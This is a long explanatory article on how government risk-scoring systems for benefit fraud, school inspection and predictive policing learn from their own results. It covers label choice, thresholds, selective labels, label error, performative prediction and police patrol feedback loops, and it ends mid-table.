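# Who decides what counts as a bad outcome when government AI learns from its own results

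## What does it mean for a government AI system to learn from its own results?

Government agencies use statistical and AI systems to choose which cases to examine, such as which benefit claims to check, schools to inspect, or streets to patrol. Many of these systems use supervised machine learning, in which a program finds patterns associated with particular outcomes in past cases and applies them to new ones. The output is usually a score between 0 and 1. Once the system is running, the agency starts to collect results from cases that the system helped select. When the agency uses these results to change the system, they are called deployment feedback. This is the only sense in which the system "learns from its own results".

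When a government AI system "learns" from its results, a computer is only adjusting numbers until they fit a set of records. This process cannot establish whether a recorded result was good or bad. People decide that beforehand by choosing which records count as failures.

It is hard to tell how many public systems learn this way, because official registers count every kind of AI or algorithm, including chatbots. American federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, and had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Some of that growth comes from better reporting, and some from NASA, which alone listed 425 uses, as FedScoop noted. A separate tally, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, counts 445 uses that agencies designate as "high-impact", a label that requires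 testing and monitoring. The Dutch government's register held 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) counted 125 published records for Britain, all but nine from 2025 or later.

### One claim, from score to label

In an invented case, a woman named Dana applies for help with her rent and reports no earnings. The agency's model compares her application with past ones and gives it a score of 0.31. Staff have set the software to flag anything above 0.20, so the claim goes to an official, who asks for bank statements and finds two payments from a café owner. The official refuses the claim and picks "undeclared income" from a menu of reasons. Dana may have had wages she did not mention, or the café owner may have been a friend paying back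 a loan, and the menu had no entry for that.

Some months later, an analyst prepares the data for a new model. Each old case becomes a row containing the facts known at the time of the application and an outcome label, which is 1 if the official refused the claim and 0 if the official paid it. The label records whether the target variable, the event the agency builds the model to predict, occurred. Here, that event is a refusal. Retraining means fitting a model again on newer rows. Afterwards, an application just like Dana's might score 0.38 instead of 0.31, because her case and a few similar ones are now labeled 1.

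The agency cares about money going to people who have no right to it, but it cannot observe this directly, so it uses refusals as a proxy, much as arrests are used as a proxy for crime. The proxy can be wrong. If the café owner was repaying a loan, Dana's claim was a false positive (a case wrongly flagged), yet it enters the data as a success. A claimant who did hide wages but scored 0.10 is a false negative (a case wrongly passed over). Because nobody checked that claim, the agency may never find out, which is known as the problem of selective labels.

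Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, high-risk requests go to an employee who approves or declines them, and the target variable, which is what the model is trained to predict, comes from the outcomes of past requests. DWP's fairness assessment of the model, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a flagged request as a "correct referral" if the employee then refuses payment.

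Other labels involve less judgement. DWP's *Child Maintenance Service (CMS)* covers a model that predicts which separated parents, now paying on time, are about to miss a payment. The department labelled around 200,000 records for it by comparing what each parent owed over a quarter with what the parent paid, which leaves little to dispute. The labels used by Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, depend much more on judgement. Its *Risk assessment methodology for good state-funded schools*, since withdrawn, describes how it fitted a model to the previous year's inspection outcomes to predict which schools graded "good" would drop below that grade at their next inspection. Such a model learns to predict what inspectors will conclude, which is a good guide to a school's quality only if the inspectors are right.

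### Where to draw the line for flagging

Somebody has to choose the threshold at which a score leads to a flag, and the right threshold depends on how bad it is to flag a case wrongly compared with missing one that should have been flagged.

Suppose 1,000 claims come in and 50 of them are wrong. Suppose also that the scores work as probabilities, so that of the claims scoring about 0.3, about three in ten really are wrong. Let a needless check cost 1 unit (the official's time, the claimant's late rent) and let a missed wrong claim cost *r* units. For a claim with score *p*, the expected cost of flagging is 1 − *p*, and the expected cost of letting it through is *p* × *r*. Flagging is the cheaper course whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*). With invented but consistent numbers:

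| Threshold | Claims flagged | Wrong claims found | False positives | False negatives | Total cost if *r* = 1 | Total cost if *r* = 4 | Total cost if *r* = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 | **40** | 130 | 580 |
| 0.20 | 80 | 34 | 46 | 16 | 62 | **110** | 350 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 44 | 156 | 6 | 162 | 180 | **270** |

Every row uses the same model. An agency that thinks the two errors are equally bad should flag claims above 0.50 and will trouble 10 people needlessly, while one that thinks missing a wrong claim is 19 times worse should flag claims above 0.05 and will trouble 156. Data can help an agency estimate the cost of an official's hour or an average overpayment, but not decide how many families it is acceptable to make late on their rent to find one more wrong claim. The threshold also determines how much the agency learns, because officials produce 200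 new labels at the lowest setting and only 30 at the highest.

Two of DWP's systems are far apart on this scale. DWP tuned its child maintenance model for precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with the stated aim of reducing false positives. Its precision was 79% on data for May 2025. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that scans about 2 million messages a month from Universal Credit claimants for signs that someone may be at risk of harm. In 2024 its precision was 15.3%, so about 85 in every 100 flags were false alarms, while its recall, the share of urgent messages it caught, was 79.7%. That trade-off seems sensible when a miss could mean an injury and a false alarm takes a few minutes to read. But priorities alone do not explain the gap in precision. Only about one in a hundred messages in the development data was urgent, whereas 47% of the child maintenance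 records were cases of non-payment, and precision tends to be lower for rarer events even when the priorities are the same.

### How a system in use changes

With periodic retraining, an agency builds a new version of the model at intervals, tests it and replaces the old one. With continuous updating, the software adjusts the model after each result or small batch of results, and nobody approves the individual changes. Agencies can also change the threshold, edit a rule that surrounds the model, or take a new model from a supplier. Any of these can change who gets checked, but only periodic retraining and continuous updating necessarily involve learning from results.

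Periodic retraining appears to be the usual form in government, and the limited published records support this, but the timing varies. DWP trains a new child maintenance model every month. The Municipality of Rotterdam's *Re-examining benefit recipients* concerns a model that the city used to rank welfare recipients for investigation between 2017 and early 2022, and rebuilt each year to include the latest findings. DWP has no fixed date for retraining its Universal Credit advances model, but does so if performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities. It announced a retraining in July 2025, and in April 2026 Trendall reported that details of the changes were still to come.

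*Key Work quality assurance automation*, from the prison service for England and Wales (HMPPS), describes a model that grades officers' notes of their sessions with prisoners. Staff re-grade a random sample each month and correct scores that prisons successfully challenge. The service stores these corrections to train later versions of the model. A formal review takes place every 18 months.

France's family benefits offices, the Caf, have waited longest to replace a model. According to Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), statisticians designed the previous model in 2018 using data from October 2015 to March 2017. The offices began using it in late 2019, and its replacement arrived in January 2026.

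None of these agencies reports updating its models continuously. When members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked whether Rotterdam was using "self-learning" algorithms, the government passed on the city's answer that it was not, because it had trained its model on historical investigations. Caf freezes each model for several years instead of updating it as checks come in, to rule out feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from.

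The distinction is less reassuring in the Rotterdam case, because the model still learned from its own selections once a year. The people with the highest scores got the invitations, and the findings from recent investigations went into the next year's model. The French model has a better protection than the freeze, because Caf fitted it to 12,000 files that staff had drawn at random and checked. It therefore does not learn from its own selections at all.

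The evidence is limited to a handful of systems in three countries, as described by their owners, who leave things out. For example, Trendall found that DWP had withheld 17 fields of its record on the advances model, citing the prevention of crime. The evidence also hardly covers police forces and private suppliers.

The other kinds of change are easier to overlook. Rotterdam decided each year how many people to invite, and inviting more people from a ranked list lowers the cut-off. From March 2026, Caf is lengthening the minimum gap between two checks on the same household from 12 or 18 months to 24, so recently checked households will be exempt for longer, whatever their score. At the Dutch benefits agency UWV, an algorithm ranks reports of possible rule-breaking partly by the type of offence. According to UWV's *Risk-oriented prioritisation*, staff look for improvements at least once a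 year, and any change involves several employees.

The prison service's model depends on two language models published by outside suppliers. Replacing either with a newer one could change the grades given to the same notes, even though no result from any prison had prompted the replacement.

A system can also update often without learning from its results. DVSA's *MOT Risk Rating* describes a tool, first built by the software company Kainos, that rates about 64,000 testers who carry out Britain's compulsory vehicle inspections. The ratings change monthly, but they are based on how much a tester's behaviour differs from that of their peers. The tool has no outcome labels, so a tester can be rated red for unusual behaviour without any finding of misconduct against anyone.

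### Where somebody decides what is bad

People settle what counts as a bad outcome at five points in the cycle, often in different offices and years apart.

1. The law or mandate. Caf's duty is to pay the right amount at the right time, which makes an underpayment as much of an error as an overpayment.

2. The target variable. Caf's model looks only for overpayments, of at least €600 in total and lasting at least six months. Underpayments make up a quarter of the sums that checks put right, but Caf argues that the great majority of them get corrected anyway: after two years 10% remain, against 60% of overpayments. The agency kept the €600 figure from 2018 although benefits have since risen with inflation, so the target now takes in smaller errors in real terms.

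3. The official who records the finding. This may be the person who refuses a payment, or somebody further back. The staff whose flags trained the urgent-message model had flagged only messages containing certain keywords, and DWP acknowledges that urgent messages without those words may stand in the data as non-urgent.

4. The threshold, which fixes how many needless checks the agency will accept for each wrong case it finds. A manager can set it indirectly, through the number of interviews that staff have time to hold.

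5. The measure by which the agency judges an update. DWP rejects any new child maintenance model with a precision below 0.62, and sets no equivalent minimum for the share of coming non-payers that the model must catch. For Universal Credit advances, DWP compares how often the model flags each group with how often employees then refuse the flagged requests. The second figure relies on the same refusals that supply the labels, so an employee who wrongly turns down a flagged request makes the model look more accurate.

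## Why does a system see only some of its own mistakes?

Records of past checks leave out the wrong claims that nobody checked, and they count wrongful refusals as successes. An agency can retrain a model on these records for years and see good figures throughout, while the model keeps making the same mistakes.

Three faults keep a system from detecting some of its mistakes, and they need different remedies. With selective labels, the outcome is unknown for every case that nobody checked. With label error, somebody checked the case but recorded the wrong answer. With performative prediction, the record is correct, but the prediction helped cause the outcome.

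A hypothetical example illustrates all three. An agency receives 10,000 claims from each of two groups, A and B, which might be two districts. In each group, 5% of the claims (500) are wrong, but the agency does not know this.

### Claims that nobody checked

Officials check 800 claims from A and 200 from B, perhaps because A's office has more staff. They pick at random within each group and make no mistakes. They find 40 wrong claims in A and 10 in B, which is 5% of the claims checked in each group.

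The agency's conclusion depends on how its analyst treats the 19,000 unchecked claims. If she enters them as clean, A has 40 errors in 10,000 claims and B has 10, so A looks four times as risky. She could easily do this by accident, because a database that stores only confirmed errors has the same blank for a claim that passed its check and for one that nobody checked. If the agency then divides next year's 1,000 checks in proportion to the errors found, A gets 800 and B gets 200. Officials find 40 and 10 errors again, which seems to confirm that the split was right.

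The analyst can correct the counts if she knows how likely each claim was to be checked. In group A the chance was 8%, so each checked claim stands for 12.5 claims. In group B it was 2%, so each stands for 50. The corrected counts are 40 × 12.5 = 500 for A and 10 × 50 = 500 for B, which are both right. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

The weighting works here because the officials picked claims at random within each group. Real officials tend to pick claims that look odd to them. If the officials in B chose their 200 claims based on the claimant's manner on the phone, which was never recorded in the file, they might find 30 wrong claims instead of 10. Applying the same weights would then give a total of 1,500, three times the true number.

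Medical researchers have known this problem for decades as verification bias, for which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work by Begg and Greenes from 1983. A study can misjudge a diagnostic test's accuracy if only the patients whom doctors already suspected of being ill get the definitive examination. The newer name, selective labels, comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), whose main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

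*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) draws on experience with a small-loans company to explain why only some of a model's mistakes are visible. When loan officers approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. If the officers refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. A benefits agency likewise has no record for checking a new model on claims that it would flag but no official has ever examined.

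### Checks that reach the wrong answer

Suppose the officials in A now wrongly find an error in 2% of correct claims but make no other mistakes. Of the 800 claims they check, 760 are correct, and they record about 15 of these as wrong. This raises their findings from 40 to 55 and the measured rate from 5% to 6.9% (5% plus 2% of the remaining 95%). The officials in B still make no mistakes.

| How the agency gets its figure | Error rate in A | Error rate in B |
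|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 5% |
| Accurate checks, unchecked claims counted as clean | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Accurate checks, findings weighted | 5% | 5% |
| False findings in A, findings weighted | 6.9% | 5% |
| False findings in A, equal random samples from both groups | 6.9% | 5% |
| False findings in A, every claim checked | 6.9% | 5% |

Weighting now gives 690 wrong claims in A, but 190 of these are correct claims that officials misjudged. Drawing a new random sample would not fix this, and neither would checking all 10,000 claims, because the same officials would judge them in the same way. Random checking removes bias in which claims get examined, but it does not change what officials count as an error.

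That definition may depend on policy as much as on skill. Dana's official had no menu entry for a friend repaying a loan, so he or she recorded the money as undeclared income. If every official uses the same menu, a random sample will give a very good estimate of how often they choose that entry, but it won't reveal that the entry is wrong.

Nobody can find the fault by checking the records either. A rate of 6.9% in A and 5% in B could mean that people in A make more errors or that officials in A are harsher, and the data would be the same in both cases. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes label biases as "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data", and recommends asking people who know the field or running a dedicated study.

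### Predictions that change the result

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Its example is a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and staff respond with extra care that may prevent readmission. The other predicts which patients will die, and doctors may respond by withdrawing treatment, after which the patient dies and the forecast looks correct.

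Suppose the invented agency checks a group more often when its risk score is higher, and stops payments during each check. Some claimants run short of money and take cash work without declaring it. Suppose also that the group's true error rate is 4% plus one fifth of its score. With a score of 4%, the true rate is 4.8%. The agency retrains the system and sets the score to 4.8%, which raises the true rate to 4.96%. After a few more rounds, the score and the true rate both settle at 5%.

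That is the 5% the example started with. The model's forecast is now exactly right, and officials who checked a random sample without error would confirm it. But the scrutiny itself caused one in five of the wrong claims.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model in this position performatively stable. No other model would better predict the data it brings about, so retraining returns the same model. They call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest prediction error when each candidate is judged on the data it would itself bring about. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as good prediction in hindsight and optimality as a claim about what would have happened under some other rule. An agency can test for stability with its own records, but to find the optimal model it has to know how people would have behaved under models it never used.

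The stable model that retraining settles on can differ noticeably from the model with the smallest average error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Without a forecast, the chance is ½ + μ. A forecast of ½ + θ changes it to ½ + μ + εθ, where ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the coin. Each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, and θ settles at μ/(1 − ε), which is the stable model. The model with the smallest average squared error has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

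With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the stable model forecasts 72.2% and is exactly right. The optimal model forecasts 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. Overstating improves the model's score because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. In the benefits example, a score of zero does best on the same measure because it leaves fewer errors to miss, although that forecast is false, since 4% of claims would still be wrong.

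So "optimal" refers to prediction error, not anyone's welfare. A zero score happens to spare claimants in A some hardship, but a model like the one in the coin example, if applied to people, would make whatever outcome it predicted for them more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable model under certain conditions. The function that measures prediction error must be smooth and curve upwards like a bowl, and a small change to the model must cause only a small change in the population. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never reach a stable model. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close to each other.

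A model can be stable without being good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) defines a model as stable if the data that results from using it cannot show that another model would do better, and questions whether such models are valuable. In January 2020, Microsoft Research gave a hypothetical example of a stable model that serves some of the people it judges badly. A university admits students with test scores above 1400. In one group, qualified students score above 1200, and in another they score above 1500. Students in the first group have less reason to work for a place, so fewer become qualified, and the university responds by raising its threshold to 1500. In the theoretical model behind this example, when no single rule suits both groups, every stable outcome tends to leave one of them worse off.

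### Which part of the system the decision changes

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops into five types by the part of the system that a decision affects. They checked these types against 27 papers. The benefit examples in this table are invented.

| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
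|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes into the system | Families refused once stop applying | The data no longer resemble the population |
| Individual | A person's real circumstances | A long wait for money leaves a claimant in debt | The data are accurate but reflect past unfairness |
| Feature | The recorded facts that go into the score | "Previously investigated" appears on the file | The record misstates the person |
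| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | Only checked claims get a label | The data no longer resemble the population |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A claimant whose payment stops takes undeclared work | The record misstates the person |

Selective labels belong to the ML model loop, and the example of the claimant who takes cash work belongs to the outcome loop. Label error is not a loop, because it can spoil a model that nobody retrains, and retraining only carries the error forward. Performative prediction is broader than any row of the table, because Pagan and colleagues point out that all five loops can shift the data in the way Perdomo and colleagues describe.

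Several loops can run at once, and some involve people who deliberately respond to the system. Applicants who learn which facts raise their score may change those facts, either in reality (by gaining a qualification) or only on paper. Pagan and colleagues call these loops adversarial, without implying bad intent.

They also simulated the loops on an imaginary online platform that learns which users like a certain item. In the ML model loop, the platform got results only from users to whom it had shown the item. Its errors soon disappeared for the group that liked the item more, but lasted much longer for the other group. Those errors faded only because noise in the data occasionally led the platform to show the item to someone in that group, which had much the same effect as a few random checks.

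In the outcome loop, showing the item made a click more likely and withholding it made one less likely. A model that began without bias came to overstate one group's interest by about 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and understate the other's by about as much, and these errors persisted. But in the feature loop, new observations removed a bias that had been there from the start, so feedback loops are not always harmful.

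### Filling the gap left by unchecked claims

The most dependable remedy for selective labels is a random control group, in which the agency picks some cases at random, whatever their score, and checks them as it would check flagged ones. This works because, under Pagan and colleagues' definition, there is no ML model loop if cases enter the training data regardless of the decision. France's Caf built its current model on such a sample, and tax authorities do something similar with random audits.

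Random checking takes a lot of work, however. In the invented agency, only one random check in twenty finds a wrong claim, and the other nineteen claimants are checked only for the statistics. The estimate is also imprecise. A random sample of 1,000 claims from one group gives the rate of wrong claims to within about 1.3 percentage points either way, which is not enough to tell 5% from 6% reliably.

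In *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, Wei (2021) treats this as a trade-off between the losses incurred while learning and the later benefit. In the simplest case, where all applicants look alike, the best policy is a threshold that becomes stricter as results accumulate. A lender would accept doubtful applicants fairly freely at first, to see whether they repay. This suggests that a benefits agency should do the most exploratory checking early in a model's life, though it would probably have to continue some checks if its claimants change from year to year.

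A control group also measures error only under the present system. In the hardship example, it would confirm the 5% but not show that scrutiny had caused a fifth of it. To find that out, the agency would have to vary how it treats flagged claimants, for instance by continuing to pay a random half of them during the checks.

Weighting costs less because it uses checks that officials have already made, but it requires more assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact answers under two conditions. The recorded data must account for why some labels are missing, and every kind of case must have had some chance of getting a label. The officials who went by a claimant's manner on the phone break the first condition. An agency that checks only the highest scores breaks the second, because everyone else had no chance of being checked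 and weighting can't correct for that. Without these conditions, the paper's method can only narrow the answer to a range, and only for certain measures of error.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), however, argues that standard corrections often fail even when the officials saw only what is in the file. Small numbers also make the estimate uncertain. Each of the 10 findings in group B stands for 50 claims, and luck alone could easily have produced 4 findings or 16, which would change the estimated total from 500 to 200 or 800.

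When chance decides which official handles a case, researchers can use differences between officials as a substitute for an experiment. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues did this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), using data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City. Which judge a defendant faced depended mostly on who was working that day, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people. The researchers started with the defendants released by lenient judges, because it was known how those defendants behaved after release. They then examined which of them an algorithm would have jailed to match the stricter judges. Lakkaraju and colleagues call their version of this method contraction.

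The stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and reduced crime by 18.7%, where "crime" means failing to appear in court. If they had jailed defendants in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 points more than the most lenient judges.

This part of the result is reliable because it doesn't require guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved. The better-known estimate, that the algorithm could cut missed appearances by about a quarter at the same release rate, assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The researchers call this a strong assumption, though their findings held up under some fairly extreme alternatives.

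The method works poorly for benefit checks. A lenient judge releases most defendants, which reveals most outcomes, but even the busier office in the invented agency checks only 8% of its claims.

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows how much an agency can learn with fewer assumptions. D'Amour comments on a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials in which only some decision-makers get advice from an AI system. If the advice is assigned at random, the trial can establish which arm classifies cases better, even though outcomes are missing in both. For an AI system acting alone, the trial gives only a range for how well it classifies cases, and that range widens with every case that the system would approve and the humans refused. Pooling both arms gives a narrower range than the 2017 method does. Still, a range that rests on no assumptions can be nearly useless. In group B, where officials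 found 10 wrong claims and left 9,800 unopened, the true number of wrong claims could be anywhere from 10 to 9,810.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines repeated retraining when outcomes are known only for accepted cases. It proves that the model can end up as far from the right one as its settings allow, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to it. In the proof, a model accepts only one kind of case, which makes up a tenth of the population. Those cases all turn out well, so retraining pushes the model to its most extreme setting. If every outcome were known, the best setting would be zero.

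Their remedy is to set a lowest and highest plausible probability for each missing outcome and train against the worst case within that range. In a lending simulation, this performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. How well it works elsewhere depends on the range, and an agency that has never checked a certain kind of claim may lack the evidence to justify a narrow one.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that selective labels can make it look as if the link between people's characteristics and their outcomes has shifted. An agency that moved its checks from one sort of claim to another could mistake the effect of that move for a change in its claimants. The paper offers a way to test a model before use when the population has changed and some labels are missing, provided that recorded characteristics explain which labels are missing.

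### Correcting wrong labels

Having several people judge each case independently removes most careless mistakes, but not mistakes caused by a rule they all follow. Suppose three officials examine every sampled claim in A, each wrongly finds an error in 2% of correct claims, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are unrelated, two of them will rarely make the same one, so false findings drop from 2% to about 0.1% of correct claims and the measured error rate falls from 6.9% to 5.1%. But if their mistakes come from using the same menu, which has no entry for repaid loans, all three will make the same ones and the measured rate will stay at 6.9%.

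Experts can also supply labels where no outcome exists. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients whose treatment decisions meant that nobody observed whether they would have recovered. It uses experts' judgments of what would probably have happened, and evaluates the model on these patients separately from those with known outcomes. That separation seems wise, because the judgments are informed guesses, and mixing them with real outcomes would hide how much of a model's apparent accuracy depends on opinion.

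Models of measurement error take another route and try to subtract the mistakes. If officials wrongly find errors in a share α of correct claims and miss a share β of wrong ones, then

measured rate = (1 − β) × true rate + α × (1 − true rate).

For group A, α is 2% and β is zero, so the true rate is (6.9% − 2%) / 0.98 = 5%. The correction is exact if the agency knows α. If it believes α is 1%, it gets 6.0% and concludes that A is riskier than B. If it believes α is 3%, it gets 4.0% and concludes that A is less risky than B.

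*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) builds on this equation to correct for label error, selection and the effects of decisions together. It estimates α and β from "anchors", facts about the true outcome that come from outside the data. An anchor could be a highly accurate test result that clears a patient of a disease, or the disease's overall rate from a separate study. A benefits agency could slip files it knows to be correct into its officials' work and count how many they mark as wrong. It would first have to agree on which files are correct, which again raises the question of who defines an error.

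In simulations with 60,000 cases, the method was right 73% to 75% of the time when it was given the true error rates, compared with 77% for a model trained on the true outcomes. When it had to estimate the error rates, its accuracy fell to between 65% and 69%. Correcting for label error with poor estimates can be worse than not correcting at all. In one setting, where the false positive and false negative rates were both 20%, the corrected model was right 67% of the time and an uncorrected model 75%. The basic version of the method also assumes that error rates are the same for everyone who receives the same decision. This is untrue of groups A and B, so the agency would have to estimate the rates for each group.

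Decisions can change the error rates too. Guerdan and colleagues re-examined data on an American programme that gives extra care to high-risk patients and used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need. Of all the patients without high need, 37% had costs that wrongly indicated it. Among such patients enrolled in the programme, the figure was 64%, probably because closer supervision leads to more spending. An error rate measured among people a system has not selected may therefore not apply to the people it selects.

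*COMBO and COMMA* (2025) describes software for data with misclassified outcomes, and its analysis of bail records has a related problem. The software can assess its own predictions for all defendants by using corrected outcomes. But those corrected outcomes come from its own model, so they cannot be used to judge the risk tool that courts already have. The analysis makes that comparison on released defendants only, which brings back the selective labels problem.

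### When extra data makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a weak model more information, as agencies often do, can backfire when the labels are biased. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to build up a given record there, so that person has probably offended less and, if where people live has little effect on how they behave, will probably offend less in future. But they are more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model trained on arrests will therefore improve its predictions of arrests while making it less accurate at predicting crime.

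The paper derives a general rule that a piece of information does harm if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with more of the recorded outcome but less of the true one, or the reverse. This could happen at the invented agency if it counts unchecked claims as clean. If a claimant from A and a claimant from B each have one past finding, the claimant from A has probably been checked four times as often and is likely to be the more careful of the two. A model that is given their groups will still predict more findings against the claimant from A.

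Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They had data on later arrests but had to simulate later crimes, which can't be observed directly. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of crime when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people. It made predictions worse when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data can't show which assumption is right, so the test shows only that either result is possible.

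Their health example is better supported, because the data include a direct measure of need. They trained two models to predict future medical costs, using the kind of records that Guerdan and colleagues re-examined, but in a version altered to protect patients' privacy. One model used 150 pieces of information. The other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also enrolled more Black patients, who tend to incur lower costs than equally sick white patients because they have less access to care.

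Retraining checks would not normally catch this, because an agency that compares the two models on recorded costs will find the larger one more accurate. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for at least a small share of cases. Such a sample may be too small to train a model on, but it can show which information to leave out.

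## Does retraining on police records send patrols back to the same places?

Retraining on police records can send patrols back to the same places if the software learns mainly from crimes that officers find on patrol. The effect is much weaker if the software learns from crimes that residents report, but those records are also biased, because people in some districts report far more than people in others. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and simulation. The field studies compare days or city blocks, so they reveal little about how patrol locations shift over several years.

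Place-based forecasting software divides a city into small squares and predicts how much crime each will have on the next day or shift. Police then patrol the squares with the highest predictions. The best-studied product is PredPol, an American system that uses a model adapted from earthquake research. Its forecast for a square is a constant background rate plus a contribution from each past crime there, θωe^(−ωt), where *t* is the time since that crime. Every recorded crime raises the forecast for its square, and the increase fades over time.

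### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city, they combined a national health survey with a computer-generated population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the places outside them.

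They then ran the algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have directed patrols at Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, although the estimated rate of drug use was about the same for both.

That result involves no feedback loop, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. To create one, Lum and Isaac raised the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent a patrol, and fed the new records back in. The gap between the algorithm's forecasts for the targeted squares and its lower forecasts for the rest kept growing. The 20% was an assumption, so the test shows what happens if patrols find extra crime wherever they go, but doesn't measure how much real patrols find.

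Critics pointed out that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and uses crime reports instead of arrests. Lum responded in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She wrote that the Oakland data did include reports that led to no arrest, and that drug crime was a practical choice because few other offences have an independent survey to compare with. She also argued that reports are no more likely than arrests to represent all crime. This is her strongest point, but it does not show that reports produce the same feedback loop.

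### Patrols as draws from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, and their proportions represent the crime statistics so far. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. No ball is added for the area the officer does not visit.

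Suppose the urn starts with one ball for each area, the areas are identical, and the officer finds a crime on every visit. The first five days might go like this:

| Day | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance of patrolling A | Area drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | A |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | B |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 60% | A |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 67% | A |

The urn now holds five balls for A and two for B, so A has a 71% chance of getting the next patrol, though nothing about the areas explains this.

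When crime rates are equal, the share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a random level, which follows a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, where *a* and *b* are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball each, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so half the time one of two identical areas ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols. With a long record at the start, chance matters much less and the result depends mainly on the old record. Ensign and colleagues used past incidents from Oakland's two busiest areas, 609 in the first and 379 in the second. If crime in those areas were equal, an urn that started with these numbers would almost certainly settle with 58% to 65% of patrols going to the first area, preserving the old imbalance without making it much worse.

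When crime rates differ, the result is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues proved that the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, even if officers find a crime on 11% of visits there and 10% of visits to the other area. They judge this against a stated goal that each area's share of the police should match its share of the crime, which here would mean a split of about 52 to 48.

The drift can take a very long time, though. Ignoring luck, if an urn starts with equal numbers of balls for each area, the 11% area would not get nine in ten patrols until the other area had about 3.5 billion times as many balls as it started with. The drift is faster if the system discards old records, as PredPol does by training on a limited period. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, with crime rates based on Oakland's estimated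 drug use. When they paired the two busiest areas, the busiest should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn moved towards sending it all of them.

### When residents report crimes too

Ensign and colleagues call a crime "discovered" if an officer sent by the system observes it, and "reported" if a resident tells the police. Residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby, so reports keep adding balls for both areas.

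How much this helps depends on the weight of each kind of record. Putting the Oakland crime rates into the urn equation gives these long-run shares of patrols for the busiest area:

| Weight on discovered crime | Paired with second-busiest area | Paired with a randomly chosen area |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
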